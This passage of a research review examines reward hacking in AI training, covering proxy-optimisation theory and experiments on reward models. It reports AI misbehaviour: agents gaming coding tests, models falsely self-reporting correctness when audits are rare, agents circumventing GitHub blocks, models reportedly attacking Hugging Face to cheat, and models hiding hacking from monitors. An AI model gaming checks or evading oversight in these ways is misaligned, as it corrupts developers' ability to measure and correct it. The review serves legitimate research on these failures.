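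A developer who had found the best pressure for the old proxy is much safer. With k = 1, that pressure is 0.6 and W is 0.18. If the developer then switches to the new proxy, W stays above 0.18 unless the pressure exceeds 1.57, more than two and a half times its old level.

### Proxies that leave something out

Most earlier theory compares optimising a proxy with not optimising at all, rather than comparing a better proxy with a poor one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on multiple tasks to AI. A self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for accommodating other drivers, so developers may need to reward speed less than they could. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested broadening the reward. A system that tags photographs might be rewarded partly for the network's advertising revenue and penalised for bad publicity, since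 these reflect values that the tagging score misses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled the omissions formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, so value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

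Suppose none of the four features can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the total can first rise to 20, when all four are at 5. It ends at 14.1, with the two rewarded features at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, it drives every omitted feature to its minimum.

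In the same example, if the system optimises fully, the designer does better with each feature added to the proxy. The final total is 10 with one feature, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. A proxy with two features leaves the designer worse off than at the start, but still better off than a proxy with one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy must eventually be ruinous. They require that, for any given level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without value falling below that level. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong.

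The condition is too weak because it guarantees ruin only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. That is a loss for somebody who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for somebody who started with 2 of each. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor, even though proxies can fail under those measures too.

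Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy can't reach the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they started.

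Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for such a loss. It does not hold in the recommendation example, because a system could abandon diversity, share attention among the other three features and reach 17.3. Yet a system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality still ends up below 16.

Neth advises stopping when true value starts to fall, building a better proxy and beginning again. To do this, the developer has to know whether true value is rising or falling, and has to decide how hard to train at each switch to a better proxy. Neth's model leaves out strategic interaction and concerns neglect more than manipulation.

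Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any policy (a way for a system to behave) above another that the true reward ranks higher. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable.

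Better alignment doesn't always make a proxy less hackable in this sense. The unhackable proxy (1, 1, 0) has an alignment of 0.82. A proxy of (1, 1, 2.1) has an alignment of 0.93 but is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning only the kitchen than for cleaning the other two rooms. The hackable proxy may still be the better one, because a robot with time for all three rooms would clean them all under (1, 1, 2.1) but could skip the kitchen under (1, 1, 0).

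Unhackability is hard to achieve because a policy can involve chance. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, scores 0.9 and is worth 0.9. The proxy ranks the second robot higher even though it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable once such policies are allowed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general result that, if the set of policies is rich enough, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. With a finite set of policies, there are usually other unhackable proxies.

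*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more practical definition by Laidlaw and others. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the base model, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is about harm, but the comparison is again with not optimising.

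### When evaluation covers only part of quality

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking is an equilibrium, not a bug that developers can fix. Their axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation captures only some of them, that the model responds to evaluation, and that its resources are limited. A fifth axiom is that each interacting pair of tools adds at least one new dimension of quality.

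In the contract model, a share θ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the principal's own objective. The distortion index of a dimension is the agent's effective weight on it divided by its true weight. If the evaluation gives weight r to a dimension whose true weight is w, the index is θr/w + 1 − θ. For a dimension that the evaluation misses, it is 1 − θ. Developers can often calculate r from the reward model, so they could predict before release which qualities the trained model will neglect.

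Suppose θ is 0.5 and three qualities matter equally. The evaluation gives user satisfaction three times its true weight, accuracy 1.2 times, and candour about uncertainty zero. The indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5 respectively. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 73 per cent of its effort into satisfaction, 22 per cent into accuracy and 5 per cent into candour.

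The index ranks the three dimensions correctly. But Wang and Huang also state that an index above 1 means too much effort, yet accuracy gets less than its ideal third. With a fixed budget, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

Ten tools that all interact have at least 55 dimensions of quality, and a hundred have at least 5,050. Wang and Huang show that the share of quality that evaluation covers therefore falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They conclude that distortion must grow too, but this doesn't follow from what they prove. The table assumes five evaluated dimensions per tool, equal and correct weights, square-root returns and θ = 0.8.

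| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Share evaluated | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 3% |
| 20 | 210 | 48% | 18% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 7% |

The loss shrinks again at very low coverage because evaluation then diverts little effort. By the paper's own formulas, increasing coverage from 1 to 10 per cent raises the loss from 7 to 24 per cent, so better evaluation can backfire. The added loss comes from neglect, though, and depends on the questionable assumption that the agent always uses its whole budget. Under that assumption, evaluation only redirects effort and never increases it. An agent that nobody evaluated would do ideal work, and developers would have no reason to train it.

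A single overall score is enough if it weights everything correctly, and in the linear model such a score has an alignment of 1. This contradicts Wang and Huang's further argument that a single score is no solution because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback.

They prove that partial evaluation leads agents to neglect what is not evaluated, and that evaluation coverage shrinks as the number of tools grows. They also state that wider coverage and better internalisation of the principal's goals each make the other more valuable, but support this only with an intuition. They conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents start to degrade the evaluation itself, for example by producing outputs that are harder to assess. They also conjecture that the principal's payoff may then fall as capability grows.

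They suggest only when discussing these conjectures that improving the evaluation could be self-defeating, because a capable agent might degrade it faster than the principal can improve it. That mechanism would differ from pressure that rises with trust. Their paper therefore does not establish that a better-aligned proxy increases manipulation or harms the developer.

### Good on average, bad at the extremes

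Developers often judge a proxy by how well it correlates with human judgments on typical outputs, but training then selects atypical ones. In an invented example, half of a base model's answers are poor, and their reward and true value are both 0. Nearly all the others are good, and their reward and true value are both 1. One answer in a thousand is an exploit with a reward of 3 and a true value of −3. The correlation between reward and true value is still 0.93 because the exploit is too rare to affect it much. The table applies the training formula to this example.

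| Pressure, b | Share of exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 44% | −0.77 |

At b = 3, training makes the exploit about 400 times as likely relative to a good answer as it was before.

A better proxy can therefore mislead a developer who uses correlation to decide how hard to train. Suppose an older proxy scored a fifth of the ordinary answers wrongly, so its correlation was only 0.54. The developer cautiously trained at b = 1 and got an average value of 0.60. The new proxy corrects those scores but still rewards the exploit. Training on it at b = 1 gives an average value of 0.69, but if the developer trains at b = 3 because the correlation has improved, the average value falls to −0.77.

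A formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) implies that if value and proxy jointly follow a normal distribution with any positive correlation, selecting ever higher proxy scores always raises the average value. Within the selected group, the correlation falls towards zero because the remaining differences in score are small, but value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. A developer therefore can't conclude that training has done harm just because a proxy has stopped distinguishing among the best outputs.

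Whether optimizing a proxy increases true value depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as true value plus an error. The error is light-tailed if its probability falls at least exponentially as its size grows, and heavy-tailed otherwise. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value rises without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

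If the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty gives little protection. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Training can raise the average reward by at least 10 by increasing the probability of outputs with such errors to 10/t. The KL divergence is then about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1 million, so the penalty almost disappears, while true value hardly changes. If the error were normal with variance 1, the same gain from error alone would require a divergence of 50.

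Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring inputs. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of value, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

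Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error is independent of value. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where value is low. Selecting for the proxy then drives value to its minimum. Value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern with independent errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general progression in which optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier than that of value.

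Gans splits the reward into a share α that reflects true quality and a share 1 − α that reflects a spurious feature. The pressure towards the spurious feature is b(1 − α), so a better proxy reduces it when b is fixed. If b rises in proportion to α, the pressure rises until α reaches one half and then falls. Raising α both improves alignment and closes loopholes, which is why manipulation can fall in this model even when the developer trains harder.

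Most of the proposed remedies aim at the extremes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the related Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a limited number of accurate labels to repair the proxy before training, and finds that the result depends on which outputs the developer labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains theoretically why combining several reward models reduces hacking. In the invented example, each remedy would help only to the extent that it lowered the exploit's score or made the exploit harder to reach.

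Marklund and colleagues doubt that developers can ever repair a proxy well enough for an extremely capable system. They calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable.

The size of this minimum depends heavily on the inputs. If optimising an arbitrary goal gives a value of about 0.001, safety requires a value of 0.5, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million, Marklund and colleagues' formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. They think that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Their main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax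 this assumption by letting a system generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would remain enormous.

### Designing the reward around the response

Wang and colleagues model training as a leader–follower game, in which the developer first commits to a reward and the model then responds according to the training formula. The developer wants the reward that leads to the best response, even if a more accurate estimate of what people value is available.

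In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. Training on those values at b = 1 raises the share of neutral answers only to 23 per cent. If the developer exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, the share rises to 69 per cent. With only two possible answers, exaggerating the rewards this way has the same effect as keeping the true values and tripling b.

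Such exaggeration makes hacking more likely, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward at some level B. They prove that the best reward under the cap gives B to outputs whose value is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The best threshold equals the average value of the trained model's outputs, so it rises as the model improves.

A threshold can also protect against extreme exploits, although Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the developer knows the user's true values. In the earlier example, with B = 3 and b = 1, a threshold on the proxy scores gives good answers and exploits the same reward. Exploits make up 0.2 per cent of the outputs, and the average value is 0.94, compared with −0.77 under the uncapped proxy at b = 3, which rewards good answers over poor ones just as strongly. But a threshold would not help if the proxy scored exploits above it and good answers below it.

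Many training methods use another relative standard. They subtract the batch's average reward from each output's reward and divide by the standard deviation. This resembles payment by rank, where trust in the score does not by itself raise the stakes, though no source makes the comparison. Doubling every reward leaves the standardised rewards unchanged. Standardising also limits very large rewards. In a batch of 17, no output's reward can be more than four standard deviations above the average, however high its raw score.

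The resemblance to a pure ranking is only partial, because an exploit that scores far above the rest of its batch gets more weight than one that narrowly comes first. The developer also still chooses how long to train and how strongly to penalise departures from the base model. If more trust in the proxy leads to longer training, the pressure to exploit it rises with trust.

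## Evidence from AI training

Unlike an employer with staff, an experimenter can start from the same AI model many times, reward it on better or worse measures, and judge the results by a standard not used in training. Most experiments, however, vary only one factor (the proxy, the optimisation pressure or the difficulty of exploits), and many record only manipulation or only true performance.

### True performance under rising pressure

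Later work followed the method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced them with the outputs of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

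The researchers optimized against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes errors too.

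Averages over many questions are less erratic. The proxy score keeps rising with pressure, while the true reward rises, peaks and falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in true reward is close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly losses build up. The best-of-n formula has the same form as the developer's payoff W in the adapted contract model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

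Larger reward models had a lower β. In reinforcement learning their α was about the same, so the true reward peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. More comparison data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger language model performed better from the start, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true rewards was almost the same.

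That gap is the only sign of manipulation in the experiment. The tornado answer raised the score without creating value, but nobody counted how many of the high-scoring answers were like it. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable models.

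Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, came closer to the comparison in the contract model. They improved their proxies by training them on more comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, from 600 up to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. Each proxy was therefore judged at its best level of optimization pressure, just as a well-informed principal would choose the best bonus for each measure.

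The peak reward rose with the number of comparisons, M, and was very close to a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87 per cent as much as going from 600 to 6,000. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the gold model's verdicts.

Their theory also shows why a better proxy justifies more pressure. Let K be the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The average gain can't exceed

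σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Once K passes the second quantity, more pressure can't raise this limit. If one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, that point corresponds to picking the best of about 34 answers when M is 600 and about 16,000 when M is 300,000.

This supports the claim that a better measure helps a principal who resets incentives well. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer normally can't do, and they didn't count exploits. They also only selected or reweighted answers, and left training a model to future work.

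True reward does not always rise and then fall as optimization pressure increases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every true score is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks answers correctly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns that true reward can follow under best-of-n and similar methods: steady gain, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. They state as a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as the pressure increases.

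That claim needs a further condition on how value varies with the proxy score. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n sampling then gives an average value of 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The answers to the riddle followed a similar pattern, changing from sponge to tornado to pothole.

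When the true score rises to a single peak and then falls as optimization pressure on the proxy increases, a developer can find the peak with a modest sample of true scores. Khalaf and colleagues call this peak the hacking threshold, and their HedgeTune algorithm adjusts the pressure to reach it. Like any such method, it requires the developer to obtain some reliable judgments before knowing how far to trust the proxy.

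### Accurate reward models that teach badly

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. In several studies, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best language model. This often has a different cause from the harm that the theory describes, though the two can look alike.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to weak learning signals. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a poor one 0.50 ranks them correctly, but training hardly favours the good one. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the answers the model being trained is likely to write all get similar scores. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its previous value. In the contract model,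 an accurate reward model with low variance would correspond to a perfectly aligned measure with a tiny bonus.

The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and a separate reward model supplied the true reward. Each of the five proxies was trained on a different mixture of Pythia's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. The experiment also included a version of the true reward that kept the same ranking but shrank the differences in reward. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

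| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy from own answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy from half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy from dataset answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with small differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward whose scores differed little between answers raised true performance more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to demonstrate the effect.

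Manipulation does appear elsewhere in the same experiment. Proxies with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the model's own answers trained the model poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The proxy in the third row was the most accurate of the five on the dataset but the least accurate on the model's own answers, which were the ones it had to score. A developer who chose by dataset accuracy would have picked that proxy.

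Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect proxy, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall because of reward hacking. Developers usually stop after a few passes, which favours rewards that models learn from quickly. If a reward is accurate but models learn from it slowly, the developer therefore has a good reason to train for longer. This is one way a better proxy could increase optimisation pressure without any misplaced trust.

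The cause is less clear in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues trained small T5 language models to give long answers to factual questions and varied the accuracy of the reward models, for example from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best results. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. They also note that the reward models that produced the best results often gave more varied rewards, which would fit Razin and colleagues' explanation.

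The study didn't measure manipulation, and it stopped training whenever the model had moved too far from its starting point, specifically to prevent manipulation. Its measure of true performance is also weak, because the independent reward models that judged the results were 70 to 78 per cent accurate, barely better than the best proxy. Judging errors could explain some of the apparent paradox.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of reward models, reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the details of the training. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory, since best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the answers and so works just as well when the differences in their rewards are small.

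Other comparisons do point to manipulation. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily under both, but true performance kept improving under one and collapsed under the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes. The language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and results were better, including about 3 per cent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. Scores on coding tests differed by less than 1 per cent.

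*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied what the reward covered. When models answering questions about charts earned reward only for the format of their answers, the reward rose to 4.7 times its initial level, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Each unit of additional reward brought 0.17 units of accuracy under this format-only reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also checked the answer. This fits the contract model's prediction that better alignment makes pressure more productive. The experiment did not test whether a developer with the better reward would train harder.

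### How often models manipulate

Reported rates of reward hacking in 2026 run from a few per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the task and on what counts as hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 6.5 per cent of runs by models that could use software tools. Hacking was rare in tasks of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents raised their proxy score without improving their real performance in 74 per cent of evaluations on one benchmark, where they had to make low-level code run faster, and in 47 per cent on another. When agents had more steps to work with, which is a form of optimisation pressure, the gap between proxy and real performance widened.

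*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further figures on reward hacking. The independent evaluator METR found early in the year that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from one coding test. In June, the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another test, and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful ones. The research group Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2 per cent of coding sessions with real users.

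More capable models do not consistently hack more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, although OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. SpecBench found that more capable models hacked less. These rates come from comparing models or tasks under a given test, so they do not show what a better proxy would do.

Another kind of test measures whether a model pursues the score for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that preferred a certain coding style and a user or developer who preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the difference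 between how often the two copies used the style. If the copy taught that the grader liked the style used it 93 per cent of the time, and the other copy used it 7 per cent of the time, the gap would be 86 points.

That was the average gap for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack. The unmodified model had a gap of 33. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Højmark and colleagues also tested successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training continued. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

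More training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to whatever it predicted would score well. This is close to how the agent in the contract model behaves, who responds only to the measure. But the experiment didn't measure how much the model hacked during the run or how good its work was, and it used the same kind of grader throughout.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, varied whether a model could see its reward. In a simulated setting called MoneyWorld, models trained with a visible balance or score learned to chase it at the expense of the actual task, and kept doing so in new settings. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest. The models trained with the display also abandoned safe actions when it rewarded unsafe ones, and returned to safe actions when Che and Wu hid it. Hiding a score may therefore limit manipulation without changing what the score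 measures.

True performance can fall sharply under a very poor proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on legal reasoning, rewarding it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for being right. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent while the proxy reward rose. The model had almost stopped giving properly marked answers, which it gave to 90 per cent of the questions before training and 11 per cent afterwards.

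Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and prove that never answering is an optimal response to a proxy that doesn't penalise it. But the model was limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) per response, and the answer had to come last. By the end of training, its responses used all 256, so the limit may have cut off the answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet separate the two explanations. They could test this by running the trained model again with a higher limit. When the model did answer, it was right 66 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent, but that figure is based on only about 35 questions.

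Hacking can also accompany real improvement, which makes it harder to notice. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes. Models found the loopholes through ordinary reinforcement learning, often while getting better at the intended task. In one game, models graded their own answers and faced occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to report that their answers were correct regardless of whether they were.

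Wahi describes a case that involved no training. Changing the written instructions of a defect-detecting AI system led it to copy the vocabulary preferred by the AI judge that graded its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 per cent, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Manipulation therefore rose sharply, but the principal was no worse off by that measure.

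### When exploits become harder

The clearest success is in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where measures such as restricting file access and protecting the evaluation software cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Task success was 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. At a fixed level of pressure, then, making manipulation harder reduced it with no clear loss of performance for the principal. However, the models were already trained, so the result does not show what they would learn from long training in the hardened environment.

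Many tasks used to test AI agents can still be exploited. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the code that checked the answers. They found exploits in 22 per cent of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. They often found several exploits for one task, so blocking one could leave others open.

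*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the search for further weaknesses. One AI agent looks for an exploit, a second changes the checking software to block it, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. The last step matters because a check that also rejects good work would make the measure less aligned. Fixes go into a shared pool, so a defence for one task can protect others.

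When one exploit is blocked, models sometimes try another. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. Many coding tests are all or nothing, so an agent that can't pass one way can still earn the full reward by finding another, much like a manager who needs to reach a particular profit figure.

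The remaining exploits may also be more harmful. In Rogero's account, OpenAI's models spent over two months of training exploiting one of its internal systems. OpenAI patched the weaknesses in July and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system, and soon after they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own tests. One incident isn't enough to show that the patches caused the escalation, but it is a reason to track direct harm as well as the number of exploits.

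Penalties for unusual behaviour have a mixed record. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not give a higher true reward at any given distance from the initial model, although they thought this might depend on their settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary reward models, but it kept rising with the penalty, so the developer could safely use a larger n.

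Improving coverage may only postpone the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on several rewards at once instead of one. Shortcuts such as leaving out the background appeared later and were less severe, but they could still dominate if training went on long enough. The remedy was to stop training early. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that reducing optimization pressure does not fix an unreliable reward, and that a better-shaped reward still fails under excessive pressure, so developers need to work on both.

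Asking models not to cheat has helped little. In a METR test from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked one task in 80 per cent of attempts under the original instructions and in 70 per cent when told not to hack. When told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it hacked in 95 per cent. SpecBench had agents review their own work, which reduced hacking on one benchmark under some settings but did not reliably reduce it on the other.

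Penalising the signs of hacking that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide those signs while it goes on hacking.

Another method allows some hacking and tries to limit the harm. Anthropic found that models which learned to hack in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the spread from hacking to these other behaviors, though the method has gaps and nobody understands well why it works. In the contract model, this method lowers the direct harm from each unit of manipulation without changing the manipulation cost.

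### Raising the pressure on a better proxy

No single experiment here improves a proxy, lets developers decide how much harder to train on it, and records both manipulation and true performance. Aouad and colleagues come closest, because they reset the training pressure for each proxy. The studies that count exploits either hold the training pressure fixed or leave the proxy unchanged.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout, and assumes that a better proxy lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss is the amount the β term subtracts from true reward, and it is at best an indirect sign of hacking.

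| Proxy and pressure | Distance, d | Gain in true reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old proxy, best pressure | 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| New proxy, same pressure | 2.7 | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| New proxy, best pressure | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.69 |

If the pressure stays at its old level, the better proxy reduces the loss. Raising the pressure to the level that is best for the new proxy more than doubles the loss, but true reward still rises. As in the contract model, most of the gain comes from the better measure, and all of the additional loss comes from the stronger incentive.

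The developer would end up worse off than with the old proxy only if d rose above about 7.9, nearly three times its original level. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so this would mean training nearly three times as long. Best-of-n sampling leaves a much wider margin, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.25 to 0.2, the best n rises from about 150 to 1,400. The developer would do worse than with the old proxy only if n went above a million, assuming the formula held that far.

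It is unknown whether developers would overshoot by that much. To find out, researchers could repeat Aouad and colleagues' experiment with teams who choose the pressure themselves, knowing the proxy's benchmark accuracy but not the gold reward. They would also need to inspect the chosen answers and count the exploits. The teams might go wrong by relying on benchmark accuracy, since the two reward models in *R-Align* had similar benchmark scores but only one could withstand the training.
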